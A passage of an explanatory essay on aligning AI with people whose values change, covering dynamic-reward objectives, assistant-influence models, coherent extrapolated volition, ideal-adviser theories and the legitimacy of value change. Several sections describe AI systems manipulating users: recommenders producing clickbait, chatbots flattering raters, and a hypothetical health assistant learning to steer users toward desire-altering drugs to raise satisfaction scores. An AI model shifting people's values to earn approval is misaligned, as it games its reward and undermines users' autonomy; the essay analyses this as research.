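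No rule based only on the numbers can be right in every case. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is scrolling on her phone on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has nudged her, she has energy and wants to be nudged in future, even when she is tired. Her scores are identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the trainer and object to an AI that makes Bob a conspiracy theorist. The numbers seem to leave out something relevant, for instance that Bob has been misled. If so, designers have to say what makes some changes legitimate and record it in a form that the AI can use. The model has no direct way to do this. Users can score what the AI does and what happens in the world, but not a change from one θ to another.

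### What would she have become without the AI?

Three of the eight objectives compare the AI's plan with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues define natural change as how the user's evaluations would develop if the AI always chose inaction. They acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. For a news recommender, they had to choose what it would show by default, and they call that choice somewhat arbitrary.

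The problem gets worse when people can modify themselves. The ambitious woman might have gone to the clinic without her assistant's help, so the natural shifts objective gives some weight to her treated self. If p is the probability that she would have been treated by now without the assistant, a period of striving is worth 5 − 4p and one of rest is worth 2 + 7p. At a probability of 25 per cent, striving scores 4.0 and rest 3.75, so the assistant helps her strive. At 30 per cent, striving scores 3.8 and rest 4.1, so it makes her rest, even if she has never been treated and still wants to work. The assistant's approach would depend on a small difference in a probability that nobody can measure, because she has had the assistant all along.

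The constrained objective has odder results, because it requires the woman's evaluations to develop with exactly the same probabilities as they would without the AI. Suppose she decides to be treated and asks the assistant to book the appointment. On her own, she would have had an even chance of giving up when she saw the waiting list. Always booking the appointment would make treatment more likely than that, and always refusing would make it less likely, so the assistant would have to book it at random half the time.

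Inaction isn't neutral either when someone has relied on an assistant for years. If it goes silent whenever she mentions the clinic, she may conclude that the treatment is dangerous, or she may rely on an advertisement when she would have asked a doctor if she had never had an assistant. Other people's assistants can also influence her while hers does nothing. If they have all recommended a drug to her friends and she takes it because her friends do, her own assistant would count the change as natural because it would have happened without that assistant's involvement. The same is true for each of her friends, so millions of assistants could together change a population while each counted most of the change as natural.

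With embryo selection, the natural alternative is a different child, whose evaluations are those of someone who never existed.

### Moral judgements that shift within two weeks

People's moral judgements also change without any treatment. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured how much they change over a few days and how this affects an AI trained on them. Participants chose which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependants and how much they used to drink. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

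On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. They were less consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

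The researchers then trained AI models to predict the answers. When they trained a separate model for each person, the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. A single language model trained on everyone's answers had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the separate models for every group. A person who answers partly at random is hard to predict even if her values stay the same, so these gaps don't show that anybody's values changed.

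A second test gives better evidence of change. The researchers trained a model on one session and applied it to later ones. For the least stable participants, its errors increased in three of the four cases as the number of questions since training grew. Gradual changes in how these people decide would produce this pattern, but growing fatigue could too.

The more stable participants also changed, coming to rely more on the features that mattered most to them. They may have been getting tired and taking shortcuts, or they may have been working out what they really cared about. If they were tired, an AI should probably follow their early answers, but if they were working out what they cared about, it should follow the later ones. The choices look the same in both cases, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

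The experiment shows that a model of someone's moral choices can become less accurate within days, at least for laypeople who judge imaginary cases. Participants received no treatment, so the experiment does not show how well a model would handle a change caused by a drug. A drug might cause a larger change, but that change might also be easier to detect, since an assistant that knew when its user started taking the drug could compare her answers before and after. With or without a drug, evidence that her answers had changed would not show which ones the assistant should follow.

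### An assistant that holds its user back

An AI can also make the opposite mistake and keep a person close to values she has left behind. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, built a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. It represents a user's values as a point V in a space of possible values, the assistant's picture of those values as M, and the values that would serve people best in present conditions as E. Two of its rules can be written, in simplified form, as:

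change in M = λ(V − M)

change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

The assistant updates its picture of the user at speed λ. The user learns from her surroundings at speed w, but the assistant pulls her towards its picture of her with strength α. The full model adds random exploration and the influence of friends.

If conditions change at a steady speed v, these two rules imply that the user's values will settle at a fixed distance behind them:

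distance = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

For example, if v is 0.01 and w is 0.1, a user without an assistant stays 0.1 behind. With a strong, slow assistant (α = 0.2, λ = 0.05), she stays 0.5 behind, which is five times as far. If the assistant updates ten times as fast, she stays 0.14 behind. Tomašev and colleagues likewise warn that an assistant whose influence never adapts can lock in values that no longer suit people's circumstances, and favour more adaptive alignment.

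The same rules can describe the ambitious woman after her treatment, although the paper's sudden shocks affect conditions, not users. Suppose the treatment changes her values all at once, and afterwards she and her assistant influence only each other. They then settle on a compromise in which she keeps a share λ/(λ + α) of the change, which is a fifth with the slow assistant and about 71 per cent with the fast one. If a clinic had pressured her into treatment, she might be grateful to the slow assistant, but if she had struggled for years to become less driven, it would be undoing the change she wanted. A drug that kept acting would counter the assistant's influence, so these shares apply best to changes that nothing sustains.

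The paper also describes a trust trap. In its model, people use their assistant more when its picture of them is accurate, whether or not their values serve them well. A user and an assistant who share outdated values will therefore keep trusting each other.

These results come from a mathematical model, which makes the strong assumption that some set of values fits present conditions best and that people gain by moving towards it. Under this assumption, a drug that made workers content with long hours and low pay would count as a gain wherever those conditions were the norm. Tomašev and colleagues do not claim that a gain in this sense is ethically good, and they note that resisting what society is doing may sometimes be morally necessary. The model is most useful for showing how an assistant's influence and its speed of learning combine, but it does not estimate how strong that influence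 is in real people.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes that designers instead treat alignment as a problem of controlling the AI's influence on how preferences develop. The resulting changes should be coherent, endorsed on reflection, well grounded in evidence, and protected from manipulation, and they should leave people more able to act. The argument is conceptual, but it draws on many experiments in which people's preferences depended on how researchers asked about them. For instance, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die. An assistant therefore can't ask the woman whether she wants to be less driven and treat her answer as a neutral measurement. The proposed conditions would rule out deceiving her, but they leave her central problem open, because her treated and untreated selves might each endorse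 their own values on reflection.

### From clicks to clinics

The training of some current systems already resembles objectives in the dynamic-reward model. A recommender that learns to maximise clicks over time comes close to real-time reward, since each click expresses what the user wants at that moment. The usual training of chatbots on human ratings is harder to classify. It resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as one step, but final reward if each fragment of text does, because the rater judges the reply after reading all of it. Carroll and colleagues admit that the second interpretation is a stretch, and all these comparisons rest on idealised assumptions about how people give feedback.

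Researchers have documented clickbait in recommenders and flattery in chatbots, as one would expect if training rewards approval however the system obtains it. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that AI can change people's opinions. In one experiment, people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model shifted their views on policy. In another, GPT-4, given basic facts about its audience, was more persuasive than humans 64.4 per cent of the time. Both experiments measured opinions, and neither tested whether a system would choose to change someone's desires to make her easier to please.

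The claim that an assistant would steer its users towards enhancement is an extrapolation from these findings, and three further things would have to be true. First, developers would have to train the assistant on people's satisfaction over months or years, whereas most chatbot training scores single replies. Second, the assistant would need some way to affect whether people undergo enhancement, if only by giving advice. Third, enhanced people would have to report more satisfaction than similar people who were not enhanced, so that training rewarded the advice.

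GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide might one day meet all three conditions. Suppose a company trained a health assistant on how satisfied its users were a year later, and users who took semaglutide rated the assistant higher because they were no longer hungry all the time. The assistant could learn to recommend the drug without representing that it changes what people want. Many users would benefit from the advice. But some would have been proud of their appetite for food and company, and would have refused the drug if they had understood what they would stop wanting. If they were content a year later, they would rate the assistant as highly as everyone else did.

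## Does extrapolating human wishes already assume that people have been enhanced?

The definition of coherent extrapolated volition describes enhanced people, but an AI could follow it by improving only its models of people, without changing the people themselves. These improvements don't have to resemble the ones a clinic offers. The ambitious woman's treatment would remove her ambition, whereas extrapolation should make the model of her more ambitious, because that is how she wishes to be. An assistant that relied on extrapolation might therefore keep her away from the clinic, as long as it started from her as she was before treatment.

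### The upgrades in the definition

Yudkowsky asks what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Education can provide knowledge, and people already grow up together, but the other two conditions go further. His example of faster thinking begins with someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week's thought, she would see a simpler way that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear. That requires only more time, but "thought faster" also covers having extra neurons, which would be cognitive enhancement beyond anything medicine can do.

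When a reader asked how an AI could extrapolate human wishes, Yudkowsky described the ideal result as what would happen if someone reached into a person's mind and upgraded it. This might involve inserting new knowledge, giving her a year to think, and seeing what she believed after fifty years of growing up.

Becoming more like the person one wishes to be is motivational enhancement. In Yudkowsky's main example, Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but says that Steve hurts other people and has to be stopped. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that this reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will deepen even after he learns that such beings are a myth. It then models Fred with less hatred, and this Fred is horrified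 that he ever wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the murder.

The same procedure could remove a kinder motive. A gang member who is ashamed of pitying his victims may believe that pity is never a reason to spare anyone, and hope to outgrow it. Learning more or living longer among other people might end his shame, but the definition doesn't guarantee it. Yudkowsky guesses that most people in every culture want to be kinder, though he calls his reasoning on this worthless. He also accepts that if only a fifth of humanity cared about kindness, the extrapolated majority might choose rules that this fifth would hate.

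### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI cannot compute. Muddle is self-contradiction. For example, she would not want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Distance depends on how hard the result would be to explain to her and how firm the steps towards it were. A result is at a medium distance if she would need long education and argument before it became obvious in hindsight, as with Fred's rejection of the murder.

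The ambitious woman's wishes about treatment are not muddled in this sense, since she would be glad of whichever outcome she got. Her volition could still have a lot of spread if the AI could not predict whether she would end up treated. Wishes about oneself can increase spread, because someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be has also left many smaller decisions open. They can also reduce it, as in Yudkowsky's example of a man who cannot choose between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if he were nicer.

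Real enhancement can affect distance even for people who have not been enhanced. If self-modification were routine, Yudkowsky would probably count Fred's rejection of the murder as a short-distance result, because it would be easier to explain to Fred even if his hatred were just as strong. For example, in a town where half the adults had taken a pill against jealousy, a jealous man might readily believe that he would be glad to lose his jealousy. An AI that gave more weight to short-distance results could then treat him differently because his neighbours had taken the pill. But familiarity is not good evidence that the pill improves anyone's values, since a successful advertising campaign could make the result just as easy to accept.

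If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

### Cheesecake and the distant future

Improving people according to their own wishes may eventually produce minds their present selves could not understand. Yudkowsky supposes there is an 80 per cent chance that people's remote future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons no one today could grasp. He thinks this may be a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Under his proposed rule, distance and spread weaken a request for something specific much faster than they weaken a warning against something.

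The rule makes sense because a prohibition usually leaves more of the future open than a command does. If there are ten possible futures, forbidding one leaves nine, while commanding one leaves only that one. But this advantage disappears when there are only two options. Forbidding the ambitious woman's treatment amounts to requiring her to stay untreated, so a distant self who could veto the treatment could also decide the matter.

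In the same essay, Yudkowsky moved this rule out of the core of his proposal. He worried that building such rules into the starting program would make it too hard for people to agree on a better one. He came to see the rule as something people might choose for the world they lived in, although he later said he would not object to a starting program that respected long-distance vetoes. Designers who wanted to protect ordinary people from the tastes of vastly enhanced ones could not assume that extrapolation would do so.

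### Self-knowledge in the later version

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, describes hypothetical people who know everything the AI knows, can consider all the arguments, understand themselves perfectly, and have better self-control or a better ability to modify themselves. This version relies more on what people would learn about their own motives. For instance, a man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes he does so out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change his mind. The AI imagined Fred with less hatred, but it doesn't have to imagine this man with less bitterness.

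Self-control is harder to define, because it raises the question of which parts of a person should control the others, as Arbital acknowledges. Most people would say that the invented drinker's goal of drinking less should control her craving. But a man brought up to believe that music is sinful may still keep slipping out to concerts. More self-control would keep him at home, while more self-knowledge might lead him to drop the belief.

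Being able to modify oneself also differs from wishing to be different. A man may wish he felt no fear, but if he could remove it and understood how often it had protected him, he might keep it. The 2004 version could lead to the same answer, since it also takes into account what people would want to want if they knew more. The later wording makes the choice more explicit, because the imagined man can change himself and decides whether to do so.

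Both versions count only some changes as progress. The Arbital article rejects asking the AI to predict what civilisation will believe in a thousand years, for two reasons. The AI would influence the answer, and without its influence people might have accidentally "blissed themselves out" while trying to modify their brains. The article instead proposes looking for changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The change that the clinic makes to the woman's desire would not qualify, because it involves none of these.

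### Imagined change and real change

If an AI models a woman with a better memory and the result looks absurd, it can discard the model without affecting her. It can also model a different improvement to the same woman and compare the results. After a real treatment, it has to start from the woman as she is now and rely on old records to find out what she wanted before.

Imagining how a person would change raises its own ethical problem if the AI's model of them is so detailed that the model is itself a person. Yudkowsky hopes that rough models will be enough. For example, an AI might be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of humanity would agree to something, without knowing how each individual would decide. Such an estimate might be enough for emergency help to humanity as a whole, but an assistant serving only one person could not rely on a population average.

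A real enhancement may or may not change the result of the extrapolation. Let p be a person before it, e(p) the same person afterwards, and X(p) what the extrapolated version of p would want. The enhancement leaves the alignment target unchanged if:

X(e(p)) = X(p)

Showing Fred which box contains the diamond would meet this condition, because extrapolation would have supplied that fact anyway. A drug that improved someone's memory might meet it for the same reason. The ambitious woman's treatment probably would not meet it, because even with full knowledge, her treated and untreated selves could each remain attached to their own values.

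The retired bookkeeper is a harder case. If he learned, while still on his Parkinson's drug, exactly how it gave him a taste for betting, he might reject the taste or be delighted with what the drug had done. Extrapolation would correct for the drug only if he rejected the taste. The condition also does not settle whether an enhancement that changes the target has changed it for the better.

### Should the AI start from people before or after the change?

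Both versions of the proposal start from people who are alive now. Arbital leaves out dead people and other mammals, partly because the living form a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process. The extrapolated wishes of the living can still give others a say if that would be right. But if an AI began extrapolating in 2060, the living might include millions of people whose parents had selected them as embryos, or who took drugs that altered their desires. The term "existing humans" would not specify whether the AI should start from what these people wanted at that point or from what they, or their parents, had wanted earlier.

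Extrapolating from the wishes people had before they were changed would give others less reason to manipulate them. Otherwise, a government that wanted obedient citizens could drug them before the AI ran the extrapolation, then claim that the AI was serving everyone's deepest wishes. The result could still favor enhancement if the undrugged citizens would have wanted the drug with full knowledge of its effects.

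But the changed people have to live with the result. Arbital includes young children and others without political influence partly because they will be present in the future. By that reasoning, the treated woman has a claim that her earlier self lacks. If the AI served only her earlier self, it might push her into a career she no longer wanted. Some people may also have no suitable earlier self, such as the bookkeeper, whose disease came before his drug, or someone whose parents chose her as an embryo.

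Earlier people can also be wrong about later ones. Yudkowsky imagines showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. The end of slavery would have horrified some of them, and interracial marriage would have repelled even most abolitionists. He is sure that something in a good future would horrify people today. Horror alone is therefore weak evidence against the values of enhanced people. But people who changed their minds about slavery could point to arguments and to what they had learned about the people it harmed. If a pill had changed their minds, they would need some other reason to think their earlier view was mistaken.

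For adults, the earlier self seems the safer starting point, because she can approve a change in advance when her wishes are extrapolated, while the changed self may approve it only because it has already happened. The bookkeeper's case shows that this can only be a default. An AI could also extrapolate from both selves and act only where they agree. The ambitious woman and her treated self might both want good health and old friends, but they would still disagree about the treatment, and the AI would face the same deadlock as under ParetoUD.

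### Ideal advisers and their critics

Philosophers theorized about improved versions of people long before anyone proposed using them as a standard for AI. The usual reason is that people often want things that will do them no good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. Loeb (1995) traces full-information theories to the intuitions that a person's good must have some connection with what moves her and that her motives are better when she is fully informed.

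An improved person's wishes are not always the right ones for the actual person. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look. Philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would advise the actual person to do. Rosati (1995) calls such accounts "Ideal Advisor" views, and describes them as trying to lift people out of their limited perspectives into an unlimited bird's-eye view. Muehlhauser recommended ideal preference theories as a promising basis for machine ethics, but in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) had already argued that the full-information approach is unworkable. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) examine whether Sobel's four objections also apply to extrapolating one person's volition.

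One objection is that a person would have too many advisers, because her outlook changes over time. Her ideal self at 30 may disagree with her ideal self at 60. Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate several versions of her that had developed from different starting times and in different ways, then let them vote and trade.

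The parliament's rules could decide its results. In Bostrom's original version, each member would have some chance of becoming dictator if negotiations failed. A 2023 note on Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing that this gives dangerous power to members who want to harm the others. Suppose such members make up 1 per cent of a parliament and would create a hell 100 times as bad as the others' heaven is good. The expected value of a random dictator to everyone else is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is slightly worse than getting nothing. The 1 per cent could therefore demand almost everything in return for doing no harm. Different bargaining rules could prevent this, but the designers would have to choose them.

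Sobel also argues that people can judge some lives only by living them, but that living one life can make it impossible to judge another fairly. For example, a woman who has spent forty years as a nun could not then try life as a nightclub owner with an open mind. An adviser might therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel doubts that remembering a life would be enough like living it, and suspects that the process might drive the adviser insane.

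A parliament would not need amnesia, because each member could live a different life. But no member would have lived every life, so their comparisons might still be wrong. Muehlhauser and Williamson think an AI may be able to tolerate such errors. An ideal-adviser theory has to define what is good for a person in every case, while extrapolation only has to give the AI a good enough estimate. This reply works best for decisions that people can reverse if the estimate is wrong.

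In a comment on the article, a writer who calls himself Eliezer questions whether living a life is the best way to judge it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think it was a great idea, but he doesn't want this to count as a reason to give it to him. He would rather judge his possible future experiences, including the experience of satisfying new desires, by his present values. On this view, the ambitious woman should consider her later contentment when deciding, but her treated self's judgment should not count equally with her present one. That protects her from the clinic, but it would also make it harder for anyone to discover through experience that their present values were too narrow.

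Sobel's last objection is that an ideal self might find ordinary life so poor by comparison that it would advise the real person to die. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare this to someone who judges her life after severe brain damage by what she could do before, and they admit that a parliament may not solve the problem. The commenter who calls himself Eliezer attributes the problem to people judging gains and losses relative to where they start. People typically feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains. If the AI scored outcomes directly, the ideal self would not see ordinary life as a terrible loss, and could still predict how much the real person would enjoy an improvement.

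Another commenter suggests that the adviser should recommend raising the real person to its own level, which would turn an imagined enhancement into a real one. A person who asked only for career advice might be told to first undergo an enhancement that would make her a different person. A comment on Arbital proposes limiting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser might then regard her as misinformed rather than hopeless, but the limit would exclude the extra neurons in Yudkowsky's definition.

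An adviser without human limitations might also lose some human values. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's argument that the limitations removed by full information help shape people's "capacity to value in the ways that we do". The ambitious woman values hard work partly because success is uncertain and her time is short. An adviser who could finish her life's projects in an afternoon might not see why she cares about them. It could still advise her well if it understood her limitations and judged by her values, without adopting the outlook that came with its greater intelligence.

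Murphy compares these worries to criticisms of John Rawls, who derived principles of justice from what people would choose in an imaginary situation. Critics asked why such a choice should bind real people. The same question applies to an imaginary adviser, even one that never makes a factual mistake.

Full information may not settle what the adviser would want. David Velleman argued in 1988 that the same facts can move people differently depending on how each person represents them. An adviser who vividly imagined the woman's evenings alone at her desk might favour the treatment, while one who imagined her finishing a great project might not. Even if both knew every fact, neither could work out from the facts alone which scene to picture first or most vividly.

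A comment on *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about Sobel's argument, suggests that the advisers might eventually be unnecessary. If fun, intimacy, knowledge and autonomy explain what informed people want, an AI could look for these directly. That would avoid many of the problems with imaginary advisers, but researchers would first need a theory good enough to predict what the advisers would have said. Enhancement could also change how strongly people respond to fun or autonomy, so a theory based on unenhanced people might not work for enhanced ones.

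### Empathy first or reasoning first?

The order of the improvements can also affect the result. Suppose a villager believes that people owe help only to those who would help them in return, but also feels some pity for refugees passing through who will never be able to repay him. His belief has a strength of 5 and his pity a strength of 3. More empathy would double his pity, and better reasoning would make him notice the conflict and permanently give up whichever attitude was weaker. He would therefore give up the belief if his empathy increased first, but the pity if his reasoning improved first.

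If the AI raises his empathy first, his pity doubles to 6, which is stronger than the belief at 5. When he then reasons about the conflict, he gives up the belief and decides to help the refugees. If the AI improves his reasoning first, he gives up his pity, because at 3 it is weaker than the belief. Raising his empathy afterwards has no effect, because he has no pity left to double. Both versions of the villager have received the same two improvements and have consistent values, but the one who helps the refugees thinks the other is heartless, and the other thinks he is sentimental.

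In this case, the AI could solve the problem by not letting reasoning erase anything permanently. If the villager set his pity aside but could still recover it, more empathy would raise it from 3 to 6. He could then reconsider, and he would decide to help the refugees whether the reasoning or the added empathy came first. But if he had lived by his principle for years before his empathy increased, his belief in it might have grown to 7, and he would still refuse. Extrapolation that includes fifty years of growing up would have to account for such habits.

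Yudkowsky would let the AI make a limited search for a coherent answer. It could vary how far it extrapolates and, if that failed, try one other order of evaluation. The limit is there to stop designers from searching until they find an answer they like. Testing for coherence would not settle which of the two villagers to follow, because each has a consistent view. In a remark quoted by LessWrong, Yudkowsky says that an AI that finds several possible end points should keep acceptable options open. It could do that if the villager were writing a will, but a refugee at his door in winter would need an immediate decision.

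### Who chooses the ideal self?

If the villager chooses the order himself, he may choose to improve his reasoning first, because his belief in reciprocity is currently stronger than his pity and that order would protect the belief. Giving the choice to his ideal self doesn't help, because each of the two improved villagers could approve of the order that produced him. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that such approval is too easy to get. For example, a brainwashed person may also approve of the brainwashing.

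Even full information can look more like a danger than an improvement. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel would turn him into an egoist. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic, and after reading it he would think he had discovered a better way to live. A fully informed version of him would presumably know what the novel says. The altruist has to decide now whether its readers have seen something he is missing or have only lost something he values, and there may be no further fact that settles the question for him.

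Carlsmith also points out how strange a fully informed person would be. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy that wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, which are probably not conscious. This version cannot explain the patterns' appeal to him, and he is tempted to choose a world of happy puppies instead. It resembles Yudkowsky's distant selves with their cheesecake, and having developed from Carlsmith's own mind may not be enough reason for him to obey it.

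Extrapolation can still be useful despite these problems, because plausible improved versions of a person may agree about some things even if they disagree about much. Carlsmith doubts that any plausible ideal version of himself would want to torture cats, for example, so he can be fairly confident that torturing them would be a mistake by his own standards. An AI could likewise rule out plans that nearly all improved versions of people would reject. Those versions would be much less help where they disagree because of how the AI improved them, as the two villagers do.

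For the remaining choices, Carlsmith concludes that people have to create themselves, often here and now, rather than forever trying to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions. An assistant that took this view could show the ambitious woman what several improved versions of her would choose and how each came to differ from her. Before any treatment, it would still have to ask her which of them she was willing to trust.

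## When is a change in someone's values legitimate?

If the ambitious woman goes ahead with a treatment, her assistant will have to decide whether to act on the values she has afterwards. It should do so if the change was legitimate, meaning that it gave her new values a proper claim to guide what others do on her behalf. Plausible tests of legitimacy include whether she consented to the change, whether she approves of it later, whether it fits her true self, whether it came about through her own reasoning, and whether she can reverse it. Each test gives the wrong answer in some cases, but these cases mostly differ from test to test, so the tests are more useful in combination.

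### Giving every self a vote

When a person has only learned something new, an AI can follow her better-informed wishes without a theory of which value changes are legitimate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues pointed out that this approach doesn't help when her values change without her learning anything new.

Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* contrasts taking an umbrella on a walk with decisions such as adopting a child or emigrating. A walker will probably mind the rain as much on the way home as at the door, but parents and emigrants may come to care about different things, so it is unclear which of their values should guide the decision. In 2019 the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed that people facing such choices should combine the values of their past, present and future selves, giving each some weight.

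The earlier example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the weights. Treatment followed by nine periods of rest was worth 8 to the ambitious woman's untreated self and 81 to her treated self. Ten periods of striving were worth 50 to her untreated self, the only one who would exist if she stayed away from the clinic. If w is the weight of the treated self, and each plan counts only the selves who would exist under it, treatment is better when:

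8(1 − w) + 81w > 50

This is true if w is above about 0.58. If the treated self could also vote on the life in which she never exists, 0.37 would be enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to set such weights, and add that a person is more than a collection of moments. Weights that depend only on how long each self lasts would also be the same whether the woman walked into the clinic or her employer drugged her coffee, and most people would think that difference important.

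### Three people who come to love jazz

In *1. Premise one*, part of a series of posts, Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable. She goes on to argue that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, depending on the process that produced them rather than the result. She takes the term "legitimacy" from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures.

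Her examples are three people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches videos that a recommender system selects and becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks. Daniel directed his own change and could have stopped at any point, while the cult deliberately undermined Elsa's ability to do either. Finley is a borderline case, because nobody forced the videos on him, but the system served its company's interests and may have made it harder for him to stop watching.

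Daniel had a reason to begin before he could hear what was good about jazz. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this a proleptic reason, meaning one based on a partial, indirect grasp of a value the person hopes to understand better. The ambitious woman has no such reason to seek treatment, because nothing about a contented life without ambition attracts her.

Ammann's account is hard to apply to changes that nobody directs. Someone who moves to a new town may gradually take on her new friends' values without deciding to or even noticing, and few people would object. Self-determination is a matter of degree, and Ammann does not say how much of it a legitimate change requires.

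Some worthwhile changes also include a stage at which nobody can turn back, just as it can be sensible to cross a hanging bridge on which stopping would be dangerous. If a person and a wiser version of her would both welcome a change, it seems odd to reject it only because she could not have stopped halfway. Ammann is wary of this argument because nobody knows what the wiser version would say, or whether there is only one. She accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, because she thinks abandoning it would risk much worse ones.

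A legitimate change can still be a bad one. A man could freely and gradually reason his way into despising the poor, with every chance to stop. An AI might have good reasons not to help him act on his new values, but the way his values changed would not be one of them.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, concludes from the account that AI systems have a duty not to cause illegitimate changes in people's values and a duty not to prevent legitimate ones. An assistant that always refused to discuss the clinic would satisfy the first duty but might violate the second.

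### Consent beforehand

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, and the same rule could naturally apply to treatments that change values. In *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017) give a reason why consent might make such a change legitimate. Suppose a woman with anorexia agrees to brain stimulation, and it weakens her desire to keep her weight very low. The current acted directly on her brain, and she may have no idea how, but she can still make sense of the change because she wanted it before the operation.

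It is hard to give informed consent to some changes. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what it will be like to become a parent until they are one, and that becoming a parent also changes what they care about. She also imagines an offer to become a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but they all judge by a vampire's tastes. Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like. That may be enough for a curious person deciding for herself, but an assistant can't infer from her curiosity whether she would have agreed if she had known what that life was like.

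Even well-informed consent can be troubling. Suppose a husband will not let his wife work or see her friends, and she asks for a drug that will remove her wish to do either. She knows exactly what the drug does, and nobody has pressed her to take it. Her consent is as good as that of most surgical patients, but it is a response to her husband's control over her.

Adaptive preferences are wishes that shrink to fit people's circumstances. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster took the idea from the fable of the fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He objected to such changes mainly when they happen without the person noticing. He thought that someone who deliberately trains herself to want what she can have may be perfectly autonomous. The wife's request is deliberate, so on Elster's account she differs from the fox.

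Martha Nussbaum's account better explains what is wrong with preferences that have adapted to deprivation. She described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water and felt no anger about their situation until a government programme taught them to expect better. Nussbaum judges such preferences against a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy and moving about freely. She doesn't condemn every adaptation, since a singer who stops wanting to be the best in the world may simply have matured. But an assistant could apply her standard only if its designers were willing to say what people need, whether or not those people ask for it.

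### Approval afterwards

*Constructive Alignment* makes later approval a formal condition. An AI may follow a plan only if the person's dissatisfaction with everything that happened, judged by the preferences she has at the end, stays below a set limit. This is meant to allow efforts that people dislike at the time but are glad of later, such as learning an instrument. But the ambitious woman's treatment would also meet the condition, since she would be glad of it by the end.

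Someone can be pleased with a change without approving of it in a deeper sense. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their desires about those desires. He imagined two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict hates his craving and wants to resist it, while the willing addict is delighted with his and would try to restore it if it faded. On Frankfurt's view, a person's will is her own when she wants to be moved by the desires that move her. His view fits the invented drinker well, because she wanted to be free of her craving before semaglutide weakened it.

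The willing addict is also the best counterexample to the idea that approving of a change afterwards makes it legitimate. If the drug gave him both his craving and his delight in it, his approval is part of what the drug did to him. Elsa approves of her love of jazz in the same way. Frankfurt thought that it doesn't matter how someone came to identify with a desire, but it matters a great deal for an assistant that might have caused the change. *Becoming more oneself?* reaches a similar conclusion about people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had brain stimulation. Whether they like their new selves is a useful guide, but it can't be the only one, because a person can come closer to their ideal self without becoming more themselves.

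Chatbot use already provides some evidence that users' approval can be unreliable. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, lead her to hand over moral judgements to the AI, or lead her to act against her own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases received more thumbs-up than average. Some users who sent messages the AI had written for them later regretted it, commonly complaining that the message "wasn't me". Since this regret came later than the ratings, which users gave immediately, an assistant that relies on approval should at least wait before measuring it. The researchers also note that deferring to someone else isn't always harmful,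 and some of the high ratings may come from people who wanted to be told what to do.

### Agreement with a true self

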